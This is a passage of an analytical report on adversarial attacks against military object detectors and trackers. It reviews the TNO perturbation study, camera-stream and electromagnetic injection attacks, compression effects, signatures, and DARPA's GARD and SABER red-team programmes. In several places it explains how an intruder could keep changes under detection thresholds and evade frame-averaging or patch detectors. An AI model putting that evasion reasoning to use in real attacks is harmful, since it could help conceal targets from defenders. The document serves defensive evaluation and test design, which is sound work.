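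Human review affects both s and q. If analysts examine every picture carefully, they find the truck themselves and the small change achieves little. If nobody looks at the pictures and no software checks them, a replacement is unlikely to be discovered, so the intruder has no reason to accept the lower success rate of a small change. Small changes are most useful for feeds that people glance at, or that software screens for crude tampering. Even an analyst who notices the truck may not suspect an attack, since detectors regularly miss vehicles.

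### A test on military vehicles

Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO tested this kind of attack on military footage in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They used videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a pickup truck, driving in circles 1 to 4.5 kilometres from the camera. They trained YOLOv3 to find the vehicles, then designed a single faint pattern to lay over every frame.

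Epsilon was chosen to balance visibility and effect. The table shows some of the results for daytime mid-wave infrared video.

| L-infinity limit | mAP | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.59 | 70% |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 5/255 | 0.18 | 14% |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 2% |

Van Lier and colleagues chose an epsilon of 8/255 because patterns of 9/255 or more became easier to see. Epsilon is therefore a practical estimate of how much an intruder can change the imagery before an operator notices. The estimate is rough because the researchers judged visibility themselves and did not test observers. They acknowledge that trained operators might notice the pattern.

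The attack worked well at distances and on vehicles that were not used to design it. A pattern designed only on vehicles at 1.5 kilometres reduced the average mAP at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same size left it at 0.55, and the same pattern with its pixels shuffled reduced it only to 0.46, so most of the effect comes from the pattern's design. A pattern designed on two vehicles reduced the average for the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02. In visible light, a pattern designed the same way had less effect, reducing the average from 0.70 to 0.19.

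The attack patterns carried over poorly between cameras. The pattern made for daytime infrared lowered mAP by only 29% on visible-light video, and the visible-light pattern lowered it by only 7% on daytime infrared. An intruder who designed a pattern for the wrong sensor or model would therefore gain much less. The main results assume full knowledge of the detector. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack of this kind generally unlikely, because military systems have several layers of security, but they consider its possible consequences severe.

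The test is good evidence that a small change can hide military vehicles once someone has the necessary access, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone gets that access. YOLOv3 was also an old detector by 2024, and the researchers don't know whether the pattern would work as well on newer ones.

### Altered camera streams

*A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) also demonstrates an attack on a live camera stream, using a small device placed between a USB camera and the computer running the detector. The device adds a perturbation to each frame, so the attacker doesn't need access to the computer's operating system. Unlike a printed pattern, the perturbation isn't distorted when the camera moves.

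Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström measured the effect in simulated driving videos with an epsilon of 8 out of 255 brightness steps. One fixed pattern made the detector report an average of 346 objects on the map used to design the pattern and between 25 and 100 on six other maps. They could also calculate a new perturbation for each frame at a rate of about 12 per second, fast enough for video recorded at 10 frames per second.

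Almost anyone would notice 346 false objects, even if they missed the change in the picture. Van Lier and colleagues point out that hiding everything has a similar problem, since a detector that suddenly finds no people or vehicles could raise suspicion. An intruder who wants to continue for months would have to hide only the objects that matter, and neither study tests this.

Someone must also install the device, and on a small attack drone that person could sabotage the camera, the steering or the warhead instead. The attack makes more sense if it is built into the equipment. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström suggest that a manufacturer could sell cameras that already contain the perturbation, and an enemy's intelligence service might prefer such a camera to one that fails and is replaced.

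### Interference from outside the camera

Electromagnetic interference falls between a physical and a digital attack. The attacker changes pixel values by transmitting radio waves that induce voltages in the camera's wiring, without breaking into the system or altering the scene.

How precisely an attacker can do this depends on the sensor. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) reports control of brightness down to individual pixels on CCD sensors, an older design still common in science and industry. A faint, carefully designed pattern is therefore conceivable on a CCD sensor. CMOS sensors are much more widely used, and *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that the attacks typically produce visible purple stripes on them.

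Range is another obstacle. In the laboratory tests in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed the antenna 5 to 20 centimetres from the target and used 1 to 5 watts of power. With the inverse-square loss described earlier, an attack from 200 metres needs a million times the power of one from 20 centimetres, although a directional antenna would reduce this.

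Their paper proposes a way to detect the interference. Many sensors have a few pixels that are permanently covered and should record only darkness. Interference raises their values, and an alarm sounds when a value exceeds a threshold. If an altered row escapes the alarm with probability u, and the rows are roughly independent, an attack on r rows goes unnoticed with probability

uʳ.

With u at 90%, an attacker who alters 10 rows escapes detection 35% of the time, and one who alters 100 rows escapes about 0.003% of the time. In the experiments, the error rate was as low as 2.7% at the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks were equally common. The check can detect only interference with the sensor, not changes to the finished file.

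### Compression and resizing

A small change also has to survive the processing between the point where the intruder adds it and the model. JPEG stores each block of pixels as 64 rounded components, from coarse to fine. A random pattern of plus or minus 8 brightness steps changes each component by about 8. At a medium quality setting, JPEG commonly rounds the finest components to multiples of roughly 50 to 120, which removes most of the change to them. It rounds the coarsest to multiples of 10 to 16, so much of the change to those remains.

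*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that JPEG compression often reversed much of the drop in classification accuracy caused by small perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method, but not by larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) gives the example of an altered image of a stop sign that a model misclassified as a speed limit of 100. After JPEG compression, the model classified it correctly.

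Those attackers did not prepare for compression. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that other researchers designed adversarial examples that survive JPEG. It also reports that this type of compression was inadequate against universal perturbations, which are patterns that work on many pictures at once, as the TNO pattern does. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation but also makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines JPEG2000 as an alternative, partly because ordinary JPEG distorts pictures badly at high compression rates.

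Resizing has a similar effect. When software shrinks a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels across by averaging, it merges every nine pixels into one, which reduces independent random changes of 8 steps to about 2.7. An intruder who knows the final size can design a coarser pattern that survives. RAND recommends processing pictures at several resolutions, which makes such a pattern harder to design.

Compression can also reveal the attack. Van Lier and colleagues note that their pattern contains fine detail that camera optics would normally blur, so altered frames can produce larger files under lossless compression. They did not test the altered video under lossy compression, which discards detail, so it is unclear how well the pattern would survive an ordinary drone link.

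### Epsilon as a detection budget

For an intruder in the feed, the real limit is the risk of discovery. Let D(d) be the chance that someone or something notices the change d, and β the largest risk the intruder will accept. The standard problem then becomes

maximize L(x + d, y), subject to D(d) ≤ β.

An Lp norm is a good substitute for D only if the risk depends mainly on the size of the change. The table lists checks that an army might use.

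| Check | What it responds to | How well L-infinity measures the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Person glancing at the picture | Visible patterns | Roughly, for patterns of the same kind |
| File size or frequency analysis | Unusual fine detail | Poorly |
| Comparison across frames | A pattern that repeats | Poorly |
| Covered pixels in the sensor | Number of rows affected and strength of the signal | Poorly |
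| Monitoring of detections | Unusual numbers of objects | Not at all |
| Digital signature | Any change | Not at all |

The norm of a perturbation in a single frame does not indicate how easily a defender could detect it by comparing frames. Suppose a fixed pattern shifts a pixel by 8 steps, while the moving scene makes the same pixel vary with a standard deviation of 40. The variation hides the pattern in any one frame. Averaging 900 unrelated frames reduces the standard deviation to 40/√900, or about 1.3 steps, and the pattern stands out clearly. An intruder could avoid this by changing the pattern from frame to frame, while keeping the norm in each frame the same.

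The norm-bounded model therefore fits this intruder better than it fits a crew with paint, because the intruder can set every pixel and has a reason to keep the changes small. But 8/255 is only a rough guess at the limit on those changes. A tester who knows which checks an army uses should apply them to the altered pictures instead of relying on that number.

### Signatures or robust training

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a feed, but some forms of it don't reveal tampering. To create a digital signature, which does reveal tampering, the camera or its processor calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel value, and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes one pixel by one step, the hash no longer matches. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes signing each image at the moment of capture, using a protected connection from the sensor. Its design also records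 a frame counter, which would help expose an old picture that someone resends.

This removes the reason to keep changes small, because q is practically 1 for even the faintest alteration. It also detects replayed and replaced images. Robust training can't do this, because a robust model correctly classifies an old picture as containing no truck.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that signatures cannot establish that the scene itself is true, so an image of a truck covered in adversarial paint still receives a valid signature. So does a picture corrupted by interference before the camera signs it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, and a manufacturer who builds the perturbation into the camera could also have it signed.

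A more practical problem is that ordinary processing, such as converting a file to another format, can remove the signed record. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes such records as necessary but not sufficient wherever an adversary can strip or replace them. An army that controls both ends of a link can reject every unsigned picture, so stripping the record achieves no more than blocking the feed. It is less able to reject unsigned pictures from allies, companies or the internet.

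Some systems therefore use softer checks, such as perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that an attacker can design content that passes such a check and inherits a legitimate history. With a soft check, an attacker again benefits from keeping changes small, because the check tolerates them.

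Satellite pictures are a difficult case because providers legitimately sharpen, align and combine them before delivery. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns evidence before the International Criminal Court, notes that their origin is often better documented than that of material posted by the public. It still calls for a record of the source, date, provider and processing history, and treats inconsistencies with other imagery from the same period as a reason for doubt. An army could ask its suppliers for the same record, with a new signature after each processing step, and compare important pictures with those of a second provider.

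Encrypting video feeds can take years. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), by a security researcher at Columbia University, suggests that the Predator feeds were unencrypted because of cost and the difficulty of distributing keys and of encrypting video when the aircraft was designed. According to Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019), the US military discovered in 2008 that the feeds were being intercepted and probably did not finish encrypting them across its Predator and Reaper fleet until 2014.

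Robust training might help until signatures are in place, and for pictures that remain unsigned. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the earlier ImageNet figures for 4/255 imply that the average defence is worthwhile once intruders alter about 0.18% of pictures, or one in 550. That rate seems high for a large archive, but not for pictures of a few sites that an enemy is determined to hide. Where an army can introduce signatures, they are the better first measure because they don't reduce accuracy and they cover changes of every size. This is in line with Raff and colleagues' preference for remedies outside the model.

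### Finding out how common it is

The public record contains an intercepted feed, a fear of doctored video, and demonstrations that researchers ran on their own equipment and footage. This is too little evidence to estimate how often intruders alter military imagery, and a successful small change would leave few visible signs.

An army could measure the rate by comparing each picture's hash at collection with its hash just before the model processes it. If 3,000 randomly chosen pictures show no unexplained difference, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which is less than the break-even rate above. The sample should include extra pictures of places an enemy would want to hide, because an intruder has no reason to alter the rest.

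Any mismatches would also show which methods intruders prefer. If most altered pictures were replays or retouched scenes, norm-bounded attacks would be rare even among intruders with full access to the pixels. Repeated faint patterns around the same few sites would be strong evidence that someone was using norm-bounded attacks.

Until such audits exist, red teams could provide indirect evidence. The army would let each team rewrite pictures on a test feed, without access to the model's output, and ask it to hide a vehicle for a month by any method. If skilled teams consistently chose small changes and hid the vehicle longer with them than with other methods, this attack would deserve a regular place in military tests. Counting the existing models that receive pictures from another organization without checking a signature would show how widely the result applies.

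## Have DARPA's test programmes captured realistic attacks?

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded two programmes on attacks against AI systems. GARD produced public tests that include patches as well as faint perturbations, but apart from one set of photographs, its attacks exist only in software. SABER, launched in 2025, sends a red team against real ground vehicles and drones. Its design is much closer to a military attack than GARD's, but no results appear to be public as of late October 2026.

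### GARD and its tools

In *GARD*, its description of the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme, DARPA notes that research had concentrated on imperceptible perturbations and that most defences worked only against particular attacks. It also criticizes robustness tests for using "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security", much as Gilmer and colleagues had done in 2018. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests built around scenarios.

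The participants in GARD included Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. DARPA (2021) announced the public release of their tools in December 2021. Armory, a software platform for testing defences, takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that predates GARD. APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed patches. Google Research contributed a set of defences known to be broken, so that researchers could practise finding the faults.

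GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024, for which the Pentagon had requested $10 million. That year, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the defences state of the art. His example of the threat was a sticker that hides a tank from a model or makes the model label it a school bus. He gave no test results for tanks, and the handover does not show that any military system uses the defences.

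### How Armory defines a scenario

An Armory scenario combines software with a threat model that specifies the task, the pictures or sounds, a baseline model, the attacker's goal and knowledge, the permitted change and the scores. Armory's *Scenarios* describes one in which a classifier sorts overhead pictures into 45 kinds of scene while an operator watches passively or not at all. The attacker wants to avoid detection or to draw attention to an uninteresting place. Testers try white-box attacks, black-box attacks designed on a substitute model, and adaptive attacks designed against the defence. They record accuracy, how much computation the attack and defence require, and the size of the change.

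The table sorts the eleven main scenarios by the kind of change. Two appear twice because they include both faint changes and patches.

| Kind of change | Scenario | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Faint | Classifying overhead scenes | Not obvious at a quick glance |
| Faint | Recognizing speakers | Not obvious to a passive listener |
| Faint | Transcribing speech | Noise with less than a hundredth of the speech's power |
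| Faint, plus a visible trigger | Traffic signs with poisoned training data | 16/255 for the faint part in an L-infinity attack |
| Faint | Recognizing actions in video | About 1 to 4 brightness steps in one attack |
| Digital patch | Recognizing actions in video | 10–20% of the picture in the tests |
| Digital patch | Classifying overhead scenes | 25% of the picture |
| Digital patch | Classifying combined radar and optical images | Less than 15% of the picture |
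| Digital patch | Detecting objects in satellite pictures | Less than 100 by 100 pixels |
| Simulated physical patch | Digital variant of APRICOT; detection and tracking in a driving simulator | The area of a green screen in the scene |
| Printed patch | APRICOT | Fixed photographs |

Armory also includes standard white-box tests on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

The quick-glance rule keeps part of the older assumption that an attack must escape human notice, though it is looser than requiring imperceptibility. It makes sense if the operator is watching, but the same scenario allows for an operator who isn't, and then the rule excludes attacks that would work. The rule also leaves the largest permitted change to testers' judgement, so two laboratories could report different scores for the same defence.

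The patch limit in the overhead scenario is too high. A square patch that covers 25% of a picture is half as wide as the picture. If the picture spans 200 metres of ground, the patch is 100 metres wide, so it would be hard to lay out and any operator would notice it. The limit for satellite pictures is also too high. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch 100 pixels wide covers 30 metres, and even a 50-pixel patch covers 15 metres, more than twice the length of a 6-metre truck.

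Armory's overhead scenario uses universal perturbations to imitate the conditions of a physical attack. Preparing one pattern in advance for many images is more realistic than adjusting the pattern to each image. But the pattern still changes every pixel, including those showing the ground around the target, so the scenario represents an intruder in an imagery feed, like the one TNO studied, much better than it represents a crew with paint.

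### The same defence under different rules

Armory's baseline results are a strong reason to test more than faint changes to the input. Its standard defence compresses each image or video before the model processes it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task and attack | No defence | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead scenes, no attack | 93% | 92% |
| Overhead scenes, faint universal pattern | 6% | 40% |
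| Overhead scenes, patch | 23% | 21% |
| Video, no attack | 92% | 92–93% |
| Video, faint changes of about 1 step | 0% | 81% |
| Video, faint changes of about 4 steps | 0% | 23% |
| Video, patch on 10% of the picture | 2% | 1% |

Compression does nothing against patches, but a developer who tested only the faintest video attack would conclude that it restores most of the lost accuracy. The 40% figure for overhead scenes is probably also too high, because the testers designed that attack against the undefended model, and a prepared attacker would account for the compression.

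On satellite pictures, compression may do more harm than good. It lowers the detector's mAP on ordinary pictures from 0.284 to 0.232 and raises it on attacked pictures by at most 0.023. If we treat mAP like accuracy, the earlier break-even rule gives 0.052 / (0.052 + 0.023), so compression helps overall only if attackers alter more than 69% of the pictures.

The scenario with combined radar and optical images is relevant to RAND's expectation that using several sensors makes attacks harder. The classifier was right 58% of the time without an attack. A patch on 5% of either the radar or the optical data reduced this to zero, even though the other sensor's data were untouched. A model can therefore combine two sensors without becoming any safer, but the result does not show that an enemy could do the same with reflectors, because the attack writes values directly into the radar data.

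### Printed patches in public places

APRICOT is the part of GARD that tests real objects. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes 60 patches that MITRE researchers designed with expectation over transformation. Each patch was meant to make one of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD or RetinaNet) report one of ten objects that weren't there, such as a person, a suitcase or an apple. The printed patches were about 25 centimetres across. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers photographed them with their phones, taking 1,011 pictures indoors and outdoors from various distances and angles.

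The patches in APRICOT work like decoys, and the dataset doesn't measure how well a patch hides a real object. None of its ten objects is a vehicle.

Braunegg and colleagues count a patch as successful if the detector reports an object roughly where the patch is, with more than 30% confidence. The table shows how often this happened when the patch and the detector matched, in digital tests and in the photographs.

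| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Photographed patches made for a different detector produced the intended object in 0–14% of cases and some object in 15–39%. An enemy without a copy of the model would therefore rarely get the false object it wanted.

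Much of the fall from 50% to 17% comes from the size of the patches rather than from printing and photography. The digital patches covered 5–25% of the picture, while the photographed ones usually covered about 2%. Patches that covered less than a tenth of the picture rarely worked even in digital form. Those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 7% of the digital pictures and 15% of the photographs. For SSD and RetinaNet, the digital rates were 3% and 5%, and both fell to 1% in the photographs.

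Even among small patches, the rates for any object did fall a long way, for example from 80% to 41% for Faster R-CNN. These rates are hard to interpret because the detectors often labelled the patches as kites, probably due to their bright colours. The volunteers photographed no plain or random patches, so nobody knows how often the detectors would have labelled an ordinary coloured square as a kite.

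Viewing angle mattered less than size, at least within the angles tested. Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 21% of photographs taken from almost straight ahead and in 16% of those taken at up to 45 degrees. It never did so beyond 45 degrees, but only nine photographs of the patches designed to fool it were taken at such angles. About 1.5% of all APRICOT photographs were that oblique. A low-flying drone can see a truck's roof at more than 80 degrees from face-on, so APRICOT provides almost no evidence about that view.

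### Finding the patches automatically

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find patches, using ordinary pictures with patches pasted in. It found 98% of the patches in the photographs, with an average precision of 0.94 under a lenient overlap rule.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained the detector on squares and circles of random noise instead of adversarial patterns. Its average precision was still 0.94, and it again found 98% of the patches. It was therefore mostly recognizing bright, busy shapes, and its false alarms were mostly colourful, highly textured objects. Braunegg and colleagues warn that an attacker could probably avoid it by using natural colours and textures. Several defences in the later benchmark of Zheng and colleagues struggled with natural-looking patches, which supports this warning.

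Detection methods that were not trained on adversarial patches also had some success. One compresses and reconstructs small parts of an image, then flags those it reconstructs poorly. It also reconstructs foliage poorly, and the resulting false alarms are a serious drawback for an army looking for vehicles among trees.

### From inserted patches to printed ones

APRICOT's patches are fixed, so an attacker can't adapt them to a new defence. GARD's digital variant, Dynamic APRICOT, solves this with photographs of green screens in 15 scenes, each photographed at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Software can then draw any patch on the screen with roughly the right perspective and lighting.

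Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* compares two attacks on a Faster R-CNN detector, using 100 test pictures. Masked PGD, which is projected gradient descent confined to the patch, made the detector report the intended object 99% of the time. Robust DPatch, which looks for a pattern that still works after random changes to the picture, succeeded 56% of the time. Compression made little difference to either attack, with success rates of 99% and 61%.

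The printed patches in APRICOT reached 17% against the same type of detector. The three figures come from different pictures and patch sizes, so they don't measure successive losses in a single attack. But they show how much a success rate depends on the conditions the attacker faces. The 99% applies to an attacker who can fit the pattern closely to the image data. The 56% is a better guide to a pattern that a designer might send to a printer, although the test included no printer, paper or haze.

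The same gap appears in satellite images. With patches 100 pixels wide, Masked PGD lowered the detector's mAP by 73%, from 0.284 to 0.076, while Robust DPatch lowered it by 39%, to 0.173. Armory's results don't include a random patch, so part of each reduction may come from the patches covering objects.

In the simulated street scenes, a medium-sized patch halved the detector's mAP, from 0.48 to 0.24. The detector missed 39% of the real objects both with and without the patch. Almost all of the drop in mAP came from false detections, which rose from 1.2 to 12.4 per picture. RAND's Humvee test had shown the same pattern. The sample was only ten pictures, and the result also depends on the attack used. In later runs of the scenario, a different attack made the detector miss almost every real object.

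Another simulated test used software that tracks a pedestrian through a video, much as a drone would follow a truck. Without a patch, the predicted and true positions overlapped by 59% of their combined area. With one unchanging patch in the scene, the overlap fell to 18%, and compressing the video didn't help. This may be GARD's most relevant scenario for attack drones, but it covers only 20 videos and one tracking model.

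GARD showed that defences that stop faint changes to an image can fail completely against patches, and that attacks tailored to each image are much stronger than attacks that must keep working when the image changes. It did not show whether a crew could hide a vehicle from a military sensor, because none of its scenarios combined a real vehicle, a real patch and a sensor at military range.

### SABER's exercises

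DARPA writes in *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The drone trials by RAND and by Du and colleagues do not contradict this, since both teams attacked detectors they had trained themselves. When it launched SABER, DARPA added in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

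SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work had been "overly focused on the model". His presentation to potential contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), marks eight places where an enemy could attack. They include the surroundings, the sensors, the link from sensor to database, the training data and the model itself, and they cover most of the ladder of physical control described earlier. The red team may combine physical measures, adversarial patterns, hacking and electronic warfare.

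The programme has two exercises of nine months each, with four experiments in each exercise.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar, a vegetation index | Colour camera, optional thermal camera |
| Task | Drive across rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to do | Lower the average speed | Make the mission fail |

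These measures are clearly better than mAP because they measure an attack's effect on the mission. For example, a patch that causes an error in one frame but doesn't slow the vehicle scores zero.

DARPA also plans to vary several conditions that many earlier tests fixed. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and will vary how stealthy the attacks are. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, and its score also depends on the decisions of a person supervising the system. The exercises could therefore measure how much a copy of the model or a less conspicuous pattern helps an attacker.

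### A score that can hide a failed attack

Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the normalized time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ add up to 1. A vehicle that averages 10 metres per second normally and 6 under attack has a P of 0.6. For the drone, the slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack, but P presumably uses the success rate, since it measures performance. DARPA's goal is for R to rise by 40% over each exercise.

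R can rise while the attack gets worse. Suppose all three weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.6, so that R is 1.67. The red team then finds a method that takes half the time and half the money but has no effect, so P is 1 and T and C are 0.3. R rises by 12.5% to 1.88, which would exceed the 10% goal for the second experiment. A high weight on P or a required minimum effect would prevent this. The slides sketch a boundary for feasible results, but without numbers.

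The baseline is also a problem. DARPA wants to know whether a red team with special tools does better than one without them, but R compares the team's results with those from its own first experiment. Over nine months, the team gets to know the vehicle and the terrain, and could improve for that reason alone.

SABER also covers only attacks that affect the AI, including those delivered by hacking or jamming, and excludes ordinary hacking and jamming. It may therefore show that an adversarial pattern works without showing that it works better than a simpler way of stopping the same drone, which is the comparison critics of adversarial attacks care about most.

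### Progress up to late 2026

DARPA planned to start in early November 2025, but the known contracts came later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

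The plan allows four months of preparation before the ground exercise. If DARPA counts the schedule from February 2026, that exercise lasts until about March 2027 and the drone exercise until about December 2027. The lack of published results as of October 2026 therefore does not suggest that the attacks failed.

On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles from DARPA's RACER programme searched for targets together at Fort Knox in Kentucky, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) also reports on the test. A question in DARPA's SABER document treats RACER vehicles as the ground system that the red team will attack, but the OKDIARIO report doesn't mention any attempt to deceive them at Fort Knox.

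The demonstration does show how people would take part. The vehicles find and track targets on their own, then send a cropped picture of each detection to a human operator, who must approve any shot. As in RAND's scenario, an operator who sees only these crops would not notice a truck that the software has missed, so a pattern meant to hide a truck from the software could be conspicuous to people and still work.

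### What a convincing operational test would report

Armies will want to know how often missions fail because an attack was optimized. Measuring this requires at least three sets of missions: one with no attack, one with the optimized attack, and one with a crude version made from the same materials, such as a random pattern. A fourth set, with ordinary netting or smoke, would show whether the attackers needed machine learning at all.

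The number of missions limits what each experiment can show. DARPA plans at least seven days per experiment, and a drone that flies 12 missions a day completes 84 in a week, or 28 for each of the three main sets. If missions fail 30% of the time with the crude pattern and 60% with the optimized one, an experiment with 28 of each would detect the difference about two times in three. Dividing the 28 optimized missions among four levels of access leaves seven per level. A red team that failed in all seven could still have a true success rate of up to 35%. DARPA would do better to test one or two levels of access thoroughly in each experiment.

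The report should give P, T and C separately, with the number of missions each is based on. It should describe what the attack required people to place, who had to place it and where, how long this took, and what the red team knew about the system. For physical patterns, it should also give the number of pixels across the pattern when the attack worked. It should count missed targets, false targets and wrong labels separately.

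Outsiders may never see most of this, because SABER is a Secret programme and DARPA has to approve any publication. Keeping the patterns and the weaknesses of particular systems secret is reasonable, but DARPA could publish the failure rates for each set of missions without revealing either. If it publishes only the change in R, readers won't know whether the attacks became more effective or cheaper.
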